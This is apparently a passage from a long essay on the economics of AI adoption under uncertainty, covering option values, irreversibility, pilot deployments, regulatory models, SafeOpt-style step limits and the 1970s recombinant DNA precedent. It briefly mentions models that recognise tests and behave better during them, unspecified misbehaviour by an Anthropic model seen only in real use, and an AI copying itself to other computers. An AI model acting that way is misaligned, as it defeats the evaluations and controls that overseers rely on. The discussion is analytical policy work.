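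The economic case for small reversible steps over simple delay is that people can collect the benefits while they learn. But it assumes that the harm stops when they withdraw the technology. If use in the first period does lasting damage, *c* has to include that damage as well as the cost of switching off.

### A second option value with a similar name

In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularised another option value, based on financial options, for firms deciding when to invest. It differs from quasi-option value, though people often treat the two as the same. Traeger (2013) shows in *What's the Option?* that quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that we postpone the decision, while the Dixit-Pindyck value is the net value of being able to postpone it, given that we will learn.

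In the example, someone who can postpone the decision and learn will get 8. Someone who must choose between adopting now and never adopting will adopt now and get 4. The Dixit-Pindyck value is the difference, 4. It also equals the quasi-option value of 6 minus the 2 that we expect to lose by going without the technology in the first period.

Traeger's general formula also uses the "simple option value", which is the value of being able to adopt later without having learned anything. Here it is 2. When adopting now is better than never adopting, but waiting is better still, the formula is

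Dixit-Pindyck value = quasi-option value + simple option value − value of adopting now = 6 + 2 − 4 = 4.

The two values move apart or together as the chance of harm changes:

| Chance of harm | Adopt now | Wait and learn | Wait without learning | Quasi-option value | Dixit-Pindyck value | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 | Adopt now |
| 20% | 4 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 4 | Wait |
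| 30% | −4 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | Wait |

At a 10 per cent chance of harm, learning would still be worth 3 to someone who waited, but that isn't enough to make up for the benefits they would miss. So a positive quasi-option value doesn't by itself justify waiting, whereas a positive Dixit-Pindyck value does.

Adding the two values counts the benefit of learning twice, because the Dixit-Pindyck value already includes it. Suppose that, at the original 20 per cent chance of harm, adopting now would also bring a one-off gain of 7, perhaps by relieving a shortage. Adopting now would be worth 11 and waiting only 8, so adopting now would be better. An analyst who added 6 and 4 would think waiting had an advantage of 10, more than the gain of 7, and wrongly recommend delay.

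The mistake is easy to make because even reference works use the terms inconsistently. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its manual on cost-benefit analysis, defines the term by comparing waiting with the better of developing now and preserving forever, which would make it 4 in our example. The chapter also warns against adding quasi-option value to a project's other benefits as if it were a separate good, like timber or clean water. Quasi-option value is the gain from making the decision properly, so someone who has already compared all the strategies, including waiting, doesn't need to calculate it.

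### When waiting is not worth it

If nobody will learn anything during the delay, quasi-option value is zero. In the example, waiting would then be worth 2, half as much as adopting now. A government that postpones a technology without paying for research or expecting anyone else to do it gives up the benefits and gets nothing in return.

Learning is also worthless if it cannot change the decision. Graham-Tomasi shows that better information has no effect if all the possible news is good or all of it is bad. Suppose that a safety study will revise the chance of harm from 20 per cent to either 16 or 24 per cent. In the second period, adoption is worthwhile at any figure below 25 per cent, so we would adopt in either case, and the study would not be worth waiting for.

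Most real tests are imperfect. Suppose a test never raises a false alarm but catches only a fraction *h* of harmful technologies. Waiting for the result is then worth 2 + 6*h*, so it beats adopting now only if the test catches more than a third of them. We can use this formula to estimate how much the weaknesses of AI evaluations described in earlier sections reduce the value of waiting. For example, *h* falls if models can recognise a test and behave better during it.

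The cost of delay also depends on how long the technology would be useful and how much we prefer benefits now to benefits later. If the technology in the example lasted ten periods, adopting it irreversibly at the start would be worth 20. Waiting seven periods to learn the truth would still be better, because the remaining three periods would be worth 8 each, or 24 in total, but waiting eight periods would leave only 16. Traeger gives an example with discounting, in which a project costs 1 and later pays either 4 or nothing, with equal probability. Waiting to learn the payoff is better than investing now only if a benefit next period is worth more than two-thirds of the same benefit today.

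There are few estimates of how large quasi-option value is in practice. The OECD describes work by Bulte and colleagues (2002) on tropical forests in Costa Rica, where uncertainty justified preserving more forest but mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the forest's benefits to other countries. Corrigan, Kling and Zhao (2008) surveyed 158 people about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa. For them, the cost of committing now instead of taking another year to learn more was over three-quarters of what they would pay for the improvement. So the size varies a great deal between cases, and we can't infer much about AI from either of these.

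### When caution is hard to undo

In Arrow and Fisher's problem, only development is irreversible, but in many others, doing nothing can also close off options. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) considers a lake that, like the murky one mentioned earlier, may not recover after the pollution stops, so the irreversible mistake there is failing to act.

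In Fisher and Hanemann's model, the authority learns gradually over three periods and decides in each whether to control the pollution. The correction for learning is the value of future information if the authority acts now, minus the value of that information if it does not. A positive correction favours acting, and a negative one favours holding back. The irreversibility effect therefore favours whichever choice leaves more room to use what the authority learns, which is not always the choice that looks cautious.

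Suppose, in the example, that refusing the technology now means losing it forever, perhaps because the only team able to build it would break up. Refusing is then worth nothing instead of 8, and adopting is worth 4. A ban that legislators cannot realistically repeal has the same effect.

Precaution can also require spending that nobody can recover. Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, modelled a pollutant that accumulates, decays slowly and fluctuates at random. A planner can make a single fixed payment to reduce emissions, and has to decide how much pollution to tolerate before paying. The planner has a reason to act early because the damage lasts, and a reason to wait because the spending is irreversible.

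Saphores and Carr found that when the fluctuations were small, more uncertainty could make the best time to act either earlier or later, depending on the costs, the rate of decay and how steeply the damage rises. When the fluctuations were large enough, it was best for the planner to act immediately, because damage in their model rises faster than the amount of pollution. If damage rises with the square of pollution, for example, a level known to be 10 does damage of 100, while an even chance of 0 or 20 does average damage of 200. As the fluctuations grow, expected damage rises without limit, but the cost of cutting emissions stays the same.

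Saphores and Carr contrast this with an earlier model of Pindyck's, in which the uncertainty was about how much the damage would cost society. In that model, more uncertainty justified waiting longer before paying to cut emissions. Being very uncertain is therefore not enough to justify either early action or delay. We also need to know what we are uncertain about and which actions we could undo.

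### Does better information always favour caution?

When the choice is between adopting fully and not adopting at all, the prospect of learning more is never a reason to hurry. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proved that if holding back is best when we expect to learn a little, it is still best when we expect to learn more. But this result can fail when people choose how much to adopt, as they do when they take small steps.

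Epstein's main counterexample is a person who divides their wealth among three periods. Saving keeps their options open because money they spend is gone. But they may save less if they will soon learn what return their later savings will earn. Better information makes saving more attractive, because they can take advantage of a high return, but it also makes them better off in future, so they can afford to spend more now.

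Which effect is stronger depends on relative risk aversion, a number that in Epstein's model also measures how much the person wants to keep their spending steady over time. Better information makes them save more if this number is below one, less if it is above one, and the same amount if it is exactly one.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) found a similar condition for a product that may turn out to be toxic. The prospect of scientific progress justifies cutting consumption earlier only if people's "prudence" is more than twice their absolute risk aversion. Prudence measures how strongly uncertainty about the future makes people save. For the type of preferences in Epstein's example, this again requires relative risk aversion below one.

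Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, replied that these exceptions matter less than they seem to. They argued that Gollier and colleagues' condition is sufficient but not necessary for the irreversibility effect. In the savings example, they used simulations to trace the failure to people's unwillingness to shift consumption between periods, not their dislike of risk. The effect returns if we simply add up benefits over time, as most studies of investment do.

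Narain and colleagues also re-examined Epstein's example of a firm that must buy machinery before it knows the price of its product, but can hire workers afterwards. Epstein had found that better information might lead the firm to buy either more machinery or less. Narain and colleagues pointed out that the more flexible choice depends on how easily workers can replace machines. If they can do so easily, a firm with few machines can adjust its output by hiring; otherwise it needs more machines to keep the same freedom.

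I would not dismiss the savings exception, because economists commonly assume relative risk aversion of one or more.

Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) likewise found that some conclusions about all-or-nothing development need changing when partial development is possible. The simplest proof of the irreversibility effect assumes an all-or-nothing choice, so it does not show how large partial steps should be.

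### When the loss is extinction

All the calculations so far multiply each loss by its probability. Fisher and Hanemann also maximised expected benefits, because they wanted to show that even someone who doesn't mind risk should give something up to keep their options open. They noted that the benefits need not be sums of money. If we measure benefits by how much they matter to people, a loss of 30 can count for more than three times as much as a loss of 10.

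Averages are also a sensible guide for a government that takes on many separate projects, because gains on some will make up for losses on others. Extinction is different because no later project can make up for it, and nobody is left to learn from the mistake.

Quasi-option value is a poor measure of this danger. Suppose the harmful technology in the example loses 30,000 per period instead of 30. Adopting now is then worth 2 × (8 − 6,000) = −11,984. Waiting and learning the truth is still worth 8, while waiting without learning is worth 0, because we would never adopt. Quasi-option value is therefore 8, only slightly more than before, even though the possible loss is a thousand times larger. An even larger loss would not raise it, because learning helps only by letting us enjoy the technology if it is benign. The expected loss is the reason not to adopt, and it would apply even if we never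 expected to learn anything.

A larger loss greatly raises the standard of evidence. With a loss of 30, it was worth waiting for a test that caught just over a third of harmful technologies. If the loss is 30,000, a technology that passes the test is worth adopting only if the test misses fewer than about one in 750 harmful technologies. A safety test good enough for ordinary products may therefore be useless for deciding whether to risk a catastrophe.

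The standard models also leave out some ways extinction happens. Graham-Tomasi, writing about species and natural resources, points out that his model includes no uncertainty about how the resource responds to use. It therefore cannot represent an unknown threshold below which a population is bound to die out.

Even with a better model, the result would depend heavily on numbers that nobody knows. If we value humanity's future at a million units, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction has an expected loss of 1 unit, and a modest benefit would justify the risk. If we value it at a billion, the expected loss is 1,000 units. One response is to set a maximum acceptable probability of extinction first, then weigh benefits and drawbacks only among the options that stay below that limit. This avoids putting a value on the future, but somebody still has to choose the limit and estimate the probability.

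Delay may also risk extinction, for example if the technology would have helped to stop a deadly pandemic. We would then have to compare the risks of adopting too early and too late, and a maximum risk that applied only to adoption would be biased towards waiting.

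## Do we learn more about AI's dangers by waiting or by using it?

The economic case for waiting depends on people learning something while they wait. In the last section's example, a technology has an 80 per cent chance of yielding 10 in each of two periods and a 20 per cent chance of losing 30 in each. Waiting one period was worth 8 because people found out during the delay whether the technology was harmful. If they can find out only by using it, waiting is worth 2, and even irreversible adoption is better, at 4.

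Since 2023, economists have applied this kind of reasoning to AI and reached opposite conclusions about how fast to adopt it. They disagree mainly about whether people can discover harms by waiting, researching or testing, without deploying the technology (learning before use), or only by deploying it (learning by use).

### A pilot in a tenth of the economy

Small steps offer an alternative to both waiting and full adoption. Suppose a tenth of the economy adopts the technology in the first period, and this pilot reveals whether the technology is harmful. In that period, the pilot yields on average a tenth of what full adoption would, or 0.2. In the second period, everyone adopts the technology if it is benign, which adds 0.8 × 10 = 8. If it is harmful, the other nine-tenths do not adopt it.

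If the tenth can go back, the pilot is worth 8.2. If it cannot, it has a 20 per cent chance of losing another 3 in the second period, so the pilot is worth 8.2 − 0.6 = 7.6.

| | Waiting reveals the truth | Only use reveals the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Wait one period | 8 | 2 |
| Irreversible pilot in a tenth | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Reversible pilot in a tenth | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Irreversible adoption everywhere | 4 | 4 |
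| Reversible adoption everywhere | 10 | 10 |

The columns differ only in the value of waiting, but when adoption is irreversible, that difference changes the best choice from waiting to running a pilot. If we don't know which column applies, the pilot is the better choice unless the delay has more than a 93 per cent chance of revealing the truth.

When people can stop using the technology later, adopting it everywhere is best in both columns, because it does more good than harm on average even in the first period. This stops being true once the chance of harm exceeds 25 per cent. At 30 per cent, reversible adoption everywhere is worth 5, while a reversible pilot is worth 6.8. Small steps are therefore most useful when people cannot withdraw the technology, or when it is probably not worth using on present evidence but might turn out to be.

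### What a small trial is worth

*Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty* (Attanasi and Montesano, 2010) reviews environmental economists' work on this problem in the 1980s. Freeman assumed that developing any part of a wild area, however small, reveals everything about the value of the rest. Fisher and Hanemann pointed out that it is then best to develop either the whole area or the smallest amount possible. Similarly, in the pilot example, if a pilot in 1 per cent of the economy reveals as much as one in 10 per cent, the irreversible version is worth 7.96 instead of 7.6.

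Attanasi and Montesano thought that people usually learn more from a larger trial. An oil company that drills deeper is more likely to find out whether there is any oil, and felling a few trees reveals little about whether felling the whole forest would wipe out a species. They defined "testing value" as the value people gain from being able to learn by using something, beyond the value of what they would learn anyway. It differs from quasi-option value, which assumes that information arrives whatever people do.

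Suppose that the chance of learning the truth equals the share of the economy that adopts, so that a pilot in a tenth has only a 10 per cent chance of revealing it. Irreversible adoption by a share *x* is then worth

2 + 8*x* − 6*x*².

The pilot in a tenth is now worth 2.74, little more than waiting without learning. The best share is two-thirds, worth 4.67. If nothing could be learned, adopting everywhere would be best and would be worth 4, so the testing value is 0.67.

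Here, being able to learn by use is a reason to hold back a third of the economy. Attanasi and Montesano likewise found that testing value can lead people to preserve more of a natural resource, because some who would have developed all of it choose to develop only a part as a test. In other cases, it leads people who would have preserved all of it to develop a little.

### Adopting slowly because time will tell

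The best-known economic argument for adopting AI slowly comes from Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). They model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may bring a disaster, meaning that people discover it has seriously harmful uses. Sectors using it at that point suffer damage, and some of them cannot switch back. They give the example of a chatbot in secondary schools, which teachers may be unable to remove even once it is clear that it harms learning.

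Nobody knows at the start whether the disaster will happen. If it is going to happen, it has a constant chance λ of arriving each year, so each year without it is weak evidence that it never will. After *t* such years, the odds of an eventual disaster are multiplied by e^(−λ*t*). If the probability of an eventual disaster starts at 20 per cent and λ = 0.05, it falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years, 3 per cent after 40 and 1 per cent after 60.

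A sector should switch when this year's gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with the new technology after a disaster. In the simplest version, where the new technology suits every sector equally well, let *N* and *O* be what the sector would produce in a year with the new and old technologies. They grow at rates *G* and *g*. Let *r* be the discount rate, *p* the current chance of an eventual disaster, η the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and δ the damage as a multiple of *N*. The sector should adopt if

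*N* − *O* > *p*λη × [*O*/(*r* − *g*) + (δ − 1)*N*/(*r* − *G*)].

The left side is the extra output this year. On the right, *p*λη is the chance that a disaster arrives this year and traps the sector. The bracket adds up what the sector would then lose over all future years, which is the old output it could have gone back to plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the new output. Sectors where a disaster would do little damage meet the condition first. Others follow, slowly at first and then faster, as *p* falls and the new technology's output advantage grows.

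This condition depends entirely on irreversibility. If every sector could switch back, η would be zero, and each should adopt the new technology as soon as it produced more than the old one. This is partly because a sector that can switch back does so the moment the disaster arrives and suffers no damage, which means the feedback delay and response time described earlier are both zero. A realistic delay would be a reason for caution even when people can withdraw the technology.

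They find that adoption should sometimes be slower when a technology improves faster. They assume that AI's capacity for harm grows with its capabilities, so faster progress also means faster-growing damage. A sector that waits a year loses only that year's gain, but a sector that can't stop using the technology suffers the damage indefinitely. With a discount rate of 4 per cent, an annual loss that grows by 2.6 per cent a year has a present value of about 71 times its first-year amount. If the loss grows by 3.8 per cent a year, its present value is 500 times that amount.

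Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with rough numbers. They assume that the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year and the new one by either 2.6 or 3.8 per cent. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, half of the sectors that adopt the new technology cannot switch back, and a disaster, if one occurs, takes 20 years on average to arrive. They set the initial chance of disaster at 20 per cent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser harms as well. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 per cent.

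These figures depend heavily on the example's assumptions. The two technologies start equally good, so there is nothing to gain from switching in the first year. The 3.8 per cent growth rate is just below the discount rate, where the result is most extreme. If growth exceeds the discount rate, the model breaks down because the future has infinite value. If the damage is smaller than the sector's output, the result reverses and faster growth favours faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman call the paper a first attempt and advise caution in interpreting it. The paper supports gradual adoption when harm may be large and hard to reverse, but it does not forecast how many years to take.

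The model also assumes that the chance of discovering the danger is the same whether every sector uses the technology or none does. The paper defends this as a simplification, since people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. But with the slower-growing technology, the adoption condition implies that no sector adopts it for about the first 18 years. If people could learn only by using it, they would learn nothing in that time, and the chance of disaster would still be 20 per cent after those 18 years.

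### Adopting faster in order to find out

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, distinguishes two ways of learning about AI's harms in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). "Lab learning" needs no adoption, while in "learning by doing", harms can be discovered only if people use the technology. His model has two periods, and the chance of discovering a harm in the first equals the share of the economy that adopts AI.

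Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, and a harmful technology also does damage of 3, for a net loss of 2. We don't discount the future. Someone who will learn nothing should adopt only if *p*, the chance that the technology is harmful, is below one-third.

If adoption is reversible, adopting everywhere is worth 1 − 3*p* in the first period. It also reveals whether the technology is benign. People will continue only if it is, so the second period is worth 1 − *p*. The total is positive if *p* is below 50 per cent. At 40 per cent, for instance, people lose 0.2 on average in the first period and gain 0.6 in the second. Being able to learn and go back can therefore justify adopting a technology that looks harmful on balance. Partial adoption is never better here, because a smaller trial reveals proportionately less.

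If adoption is irreversible, people have to weigh what they learn against what they lock in. At a 30 per cent chance of harm, adoption by a share *x* in the first period is worth

0.1 + 0.7*x* − 0.6*x*²,

which is highest when *x* is about 0.58. At other probabilities, the best first step also differs from what people would do if they could learn nothing:

| Chance of harm | Without learning | With learning by use |
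|---|---|---|
| 20% or less | Adopt everywhere | Adopt everywhere |
| 30% | Adopt everywhere | Adopt in about 58% |
| 35% | Never adopt | Adopt in about 46% |
| Above about 38% | Never adopt | Never adopt |

So learning by use makes optimists more cautious and some pessimists less so. These figures come from working through the payoffs in Gans's model. The January 2024 draft contains two formulas that do not follow from those payoffs, and one of them would favour reversible adoption in this example even if harm were certain.

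In its summary of Gans's work, Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* describes the case for a pause as depending on what we can learn about harms during it. But Gans assumes that the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of people who use the technology, which is as strong an assumption as the one it replaces. It implies that a trial on 1 per cent of people will miss 99 harmful technologies out of 100. Many harms are easier to find than that, such as those a few hundred testers would run into in a week.

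Gans's newspaper article *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) draws a more moderate conclusion than the model. It recommends more small-scale experiments, to find harms while the damage can still be limited, and institutional changes that would make AI easier to withdraw. This is close to the small-steps strategy, but it makes sense only if small experiments reveal disproportionately much about AI's dangers for their size.

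### Testing before release

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model a developer who can give an AI system to a limited group of users before deciding whether to release it to everyone. They assume that the chance of this test producing useful information rises quickly with the first few users and more slowly after that.

Suppose that the technology in the 10/30 example has a 60 per cent chance of being harmful, and that the chance of learning whether it is harmful is the square root of the share of people who test it. Releasing it to everyone would lose 14 on average in the first period. Testing it on 2 per cent of people would lose only 0.28 on average, and would have a 14 per cent chance of revealing whether it is harmful. That knowledge is worth 4, so a 14 per cent chance of it is worth about 0.57, and the test gains about 0.29 after subtracting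 the loss. Under Gans's assumption, the same test would have a 2 per cent chance of revealing whether the technology is harmful, and would not be worth running.

Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a two-stage rule. If an AI system's expected benefits exceed its expected harms, the regulator allows immediate release. Otherwise the regulator limits the system to a test group, then uses the results to approve it or order its withdrawal. If enough uncertainty remains after the test, withdrawal may be best even when the test has found little harm.

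The usual economic remedy for harm to others is a tax equal to the damage. One argument against using it here is that developers may be more optimistic than the regulator. A developer that thinks its system is harmless will expect to pay little tax on future damage and will release it anyway. The regulator could instead tax expected damage and charge optimistic developers more, but developers would then pretend to be worried to pay less. A limit on the number of users works whatever the developer believes. It also helps when the damage would exceed what the developer could pay.

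Their example of such a test is Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview. They report that when they first presented the paper, many people found it implausible that a company would hold back a release to learn about the risks to society. The example is apt, but Anthropic also wanted to give defenders time to patch their software, and going slowly has that benefit even if nobody learns anything new about the model.

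The main result assumes that the developer can withdraw the system. Guerreiro and colleagues discuss irreversible release only briefly. They treat it as a case in which the second period doesn't count, so a test has no value and the regulator either allows or forbids release. This understates the value of small trials. In the pilot example, an irreversible trial was still valuable because it committed only a tenth of the economy, and its results could guide the decision about the rest.

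### When a good record breeds too much confidence

All these models assume that the regulator understands how people will learn about the harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2025), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, look for a rule that works reasonably well even if the regulator doesn't understand this. In their model, a firm develops a technology in steps that it cannot undo. The firm and the regulator both learn as development proceeds, but the firm learns more, and the regulator doesn't know what the firm learns or how quickly. The firm is also more willing to take risks, perhaps because others will bear part of the damage or because it is racing a competitor.

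One danger has been called weak optimism. Suppose a firm can gain 10 from its next step if the technology is benign. If the technology is harmful, society loses 30, but the firm bears only 10 of that. Judging by this step alone, the firm will go ahead if the chance of harm is below 50 per cent, while society should do so only if it is below 25 per cent. Suppose the firm starts with an estimate of 45 per cent and takes three steps without incident, which lower the estimate to 40, then 35, then 30 per cent. The firm has good reason to become more confident after each step, but society would have wanted it to stop at every point because the estimate never fell below 25 per cent.

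This pattern is likely when harm is rare and extreme, as with a pandemic or an AI catastrophe, because nearly every step before the disaster will look like a success. Koh and Sanguanmoo quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, describing gradual release and learning from experience as the best way to make AI safe. They reply that a little learning can lead to worse results than none if nothing limits how the firm acts on it, because a firm that expected to learn nothing might never have started.

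Their remedy is a hard limit on how far the firm may go. The regulator sets the limit at the point where its own evidence would lead it to stop, and raises or lowers it as that evidence improves or worsens. Below the limit, the firm pays no extra tax for continuing. If the firm stops early, we can trust the decision, because the regulator is more cautious and would also have stopped if it had the same information. At the limit, the firm must stop, however confident it is privately.

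The limit will sometimes be too strict. A firm may have excellent private evidence that the next step is safe, but the rule will hold it back until the regulator has seen enough to agree. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not think planning for the worst case is usually a good guide to policy, but they defend it for risky technologies because the possible losses are so large. The rule also depends on the regulator having evidence of its own, because a regulator who learns nothing can never raise the limit.

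### Which dangers are like which model

The four papers give different advice because they make different assumptions about learning, and then about whether people can go back.

| | How people learn | Can they go back? | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | With time, whether or not anyone uses the technology | Not in every sector | Adopt gradually, leaving the most dangerous sectors until last |
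| Gans | Only by use, in proportion to its scale | Both cases | If reversible, adopt everywhere unless harm is too likely; otherwise often adopt in part |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | From a limited test, with most of the gain from the first users | Yes | If expected harm exceeds benefit, test first, then approve or withdraw |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | As development proceeds, the firm more than the regulator | No | Set a hard limit and move it as the regulator learns |

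The most important assumption is about whether learning depends on how much people use the technology. None of the papers measures this for AI, and it probably varies from one harm to another.

Lab learning works best when a system behaves the same way in the laboratory as in the world. Gans gives medicines and building standards as examples. In AI, the nearest equivalents are harms that follow directly from a model's abilities, such as finding flaws in software or explaining how to make a weapon. Testers can measure these abilities before release, and researchers can improve the tests during a delay, so a pause is most useful for learning about these harms. It is less useful if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, as earlier sections described.

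Other harms depend on how millions of people react. Gans argues that the effects of misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers are hard to assess without real deployment. Laboratory results may also overstate the harm. Chatbots might demotivate students at first by making their work harder to assess, but later give them better personal teaching, and a short trial would show only the first effect. A trial in a few school districts could teach us much more about such harms than a delay without any use. But some effects appear only at scale. If one company automates its accounts department, the accountants can find work elsewhere, but this doesn't tell us what would happen if every company did the same.

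Deliberate misuse fits neither case well. A trial with trusted customers is safe because they are unlikely to misuse the system, but for the same reason it doesn't show what criminals would do with it. A developer who gave the system to a random tenth of the public would learn more, but would also give it to about a tenth of the criminals. Red-teaming, in which a developer hires experts to look for weaknesses, lets the developer learn about misuse without allowing it. But it can miss what a larger group would think of, and OpenAI has found some harms only in real use.

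Learning about misbehaviour by the model itself may require both testing and use. Researchers can look for it in tests, but the most worrying behaviour of Claude Mythos Preview appeared only when Anthropic's employees used it for real work. A few closely monitored users were enough to reveal it, which is closer to the assumption of Guerreiro and colleagues than to Gans's. But a trial without incident is weak evidence of safety if a model would cause harm only in rare circumstances, or only once it controlled something important. Koh and Sanguanmoo's warning applies in those cases.

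Learning by use is least attractive when the harm could be catastrophic. If the harmful technology in the 10/30 example lost 30,000 per period instead of 30, even a reversible pilot in a tenth of the economy would be worth about −591, although it would reveal the truth. The pilot would be worth running only if it covered less than about one part in 750 of the economy. These figures assume that a small trial can do only a little harm. An AI system that could copy itself to other computers, or help one person to start a pandemic, might do as much damage in a pilot as in a full release.

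A government can also learn from use in other countries. If one country adopts AI tutors and another waits five years, the second can see what happened to the first country's students. The second country seems to learn just by waiting, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, but it learns only because the first country used the tutors, and no country would learn this way if they all waited.

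## What counts as a safe baseline, and how large may a step be?

A pilot limits harm only if it starts from a safe configuration and a small trial can do only a little damage. Engineers face the same problem when tuning a robot, because a bad setting may make it crash. In 2015, Yanan Sui and colleagues published SafeOpt, an algorithm that starts from settings known to be safe and tries a new one only if its worst plausible result would still be acceptable. SafeOpt is a mathematical version of the small-steps strategy, so we can use it to work out what developers would need to know to decide how large a step may be.

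### A rule for the size of a step

Let *f*(*x*) be the safety of a setting *x*, and let the floor *h* be the lowest level of safety the engineers will accept. They can measure *f*(*x*) only with some error, so they calculate a range that almost certainly contains it, with lower end ℓ(*x*). They also need the maximum slope *L* (the Lipschitz constant), which is the most that safety can change when the setting changes by one unit.

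*A Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Approach to Safe Controller Design* (2023) goes through the algorithm step by step. Its central rule is that an untried setting *x*′ counts as safe if

ℓ(*x*) − *L* × *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≥ *h*

for some setting *x* already in the safe set, where *d*(*x*, *x*′) is the distance between the two. The longest step the engineers may take is therefore (ℓ(*x*) − *h*)/*L*, the safety margin divided by the maximum slope.

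Suppose the engineers measure a safety of 10, accept nothing below 6, and assume that safety falls by at most 2 for each unit they move. If the measurement is exact, they can take a step of up to (10 − 6)/2 = 2, which leaves safety at 6 in the worst case. If the measurement could be wrong by 1, they have to calculate from 9, and the longest step shrinks to 1.5. Steps also get shorter near the floor. At a safety of 7, even with an exact measurement, the engineers can move only 0.5.

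If the true slope is 5, a step of 2 can end at 10 − 5 × 2 = 0, far below the floor, even though the engineers followed the rule. The longest safe step was 0.8. They could have protected themselves by taking a smaller step than the rule allowed. After a first step of 0.5, safety would have been 7.5 at worst, and a fall that steep would have shown them that their assumption was wrong while they were still above the floor. But this precaution fails if safety stays level at first and drops steeply later, because engineers can measure the slope only where they have already been.

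*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) assumes that the engineers know the maximum slope before they begin. It also mentions popular versions of SafeOpt that determine which settings are safe without using a maximum slope. These versions rely instead on a statistical model of how safety varies between settings, which is still an assumption about settings nobody has tried.

A robot can fail in more than one way, and *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends SafeOpt to several safety requirements at once. A new setting must stay above the minimum for every requirement, so the tightest one limits the step. If an AI developer has a safety margin of 4 for cyberattacks but only 1 for biological weapons, and each margin can shrink by at most 2 per unit of change, the developer can move at most 0.5 units.

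The algorithm does not check the engineers' claim that every setting in the initial set is above the floor. If the claim is wrong, later calculations can be wrong too.

### The far side of an unsafe gap

*Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) explains how Sui and colleagues defined the largest area that a safe search can reach. Their definition starts with the settings known to be safe, adds every setting that must also be safe given the maximum slope, and repeats this step until there is nothing left to add. A safe search cannot reach a setting outside the final set, however good that setting is.

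In a simple example, safety along a line is 10 at position 0, falls by 1 per unit to 4 at position 6, then rises by 1 per unit to 20 at position 22. With a floor of 6, only the positions between 4 and 8 are unsafe. Engineers who start at 0 and assume that safety could fall by up to 2 per unit can take a step of 2, then 1, then 0.5, with each step half as long as the one before. They get ever closer to position 4 but never pass it, so they never reach position 22, which is twice as safe as where they started.

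Skill and patience would not help the engineers, because the same gap stops any method that never goes below the floor. They would need other information, such as a reliable theory or a simulation, to justify jumping across. If a safer arrangement of AI lies beyond a dangerous stage of development, developers who take small steps and keep to a fixed floor will not reach it either. They would have to stay where they are, find a way around, or accept more risk for a time.

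### How biologists chose a baseline

In the 1970s, biologists had to choose a baseline and a step size for recombinant DNA research without knowing how quickly the risk would rise with each step. They began by stopping the work that worried them most. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other American scientists asked colleagues worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

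In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how recombinant DNA research could resume. They agreed on graded containment, which regulators later adopted.

In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for the research it funded. They set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory bench to sealed cabinets behind airlocks, and three levels of biological containment, based on how well the bacteria could survive if they escaped. The second biological level required that no more than one in 100 million bacteria be able to maintain the inserted DNA outside the laboratory. DNA from primates needed stricter containment than DNA from birds or other mammals, because any virus hidden in it was more likely to infect people. The guidelines therefore had a numerical safety minimum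 and a rough measure of how large a step an experiment was, although both rested on expert judgement.

Specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 and concluded that the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* could not realistically become an epidemic germ. At the NIH, Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and colleagues tried to produce the feared accident in a maximum-containment laboratory. They put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that easily infects mice, into bacteria and exposed mice to the bacteria. The living bacteria did not infect the mice with the virus. The NIH relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978 and again over the next few years. By the early 1980s, researchers could do most experiments with the standard strain under little more than ordinary laboratory precautions.

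This worked for several reasons. The pause gave biologists a baseline that nobody disputed, because without these experiments the world was as safe as it had been before they were possible. Biologists could also contain the hazard and test it, as Morone and Woodhouse pointed out, and tests on bacteria and mice gave results in weeks or months. Most American academic laboratories also depended on a single funder, which could require them to follow the guidelines. The guidelines did not bind companies, though many followed them voluntarily.

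The starting rules turned out to be too strict, so correcting them meant letting researchers do more, which is much easier than taking away something people already use. But the Asilomar organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda, so although the episode was a success in preventing accidents, we can learn little from it about deliberate misuse.

AI developers did not stop work before choosing a baseline, and their baseline includes models that the public already uses. They can test a model in a sealed-off computer system, but they have no equivalent of a bacterium that dies when it leaves the laboratory, and customers want a model that works in the outside world.

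### Measuring the distance between two models

To follow a rule like SafeOpt's, a developer would need a measure of the distance between one model and the next. Anthropic used effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Doubling both the computation and the efficiency of the algorithms raises effective compute fourfold.

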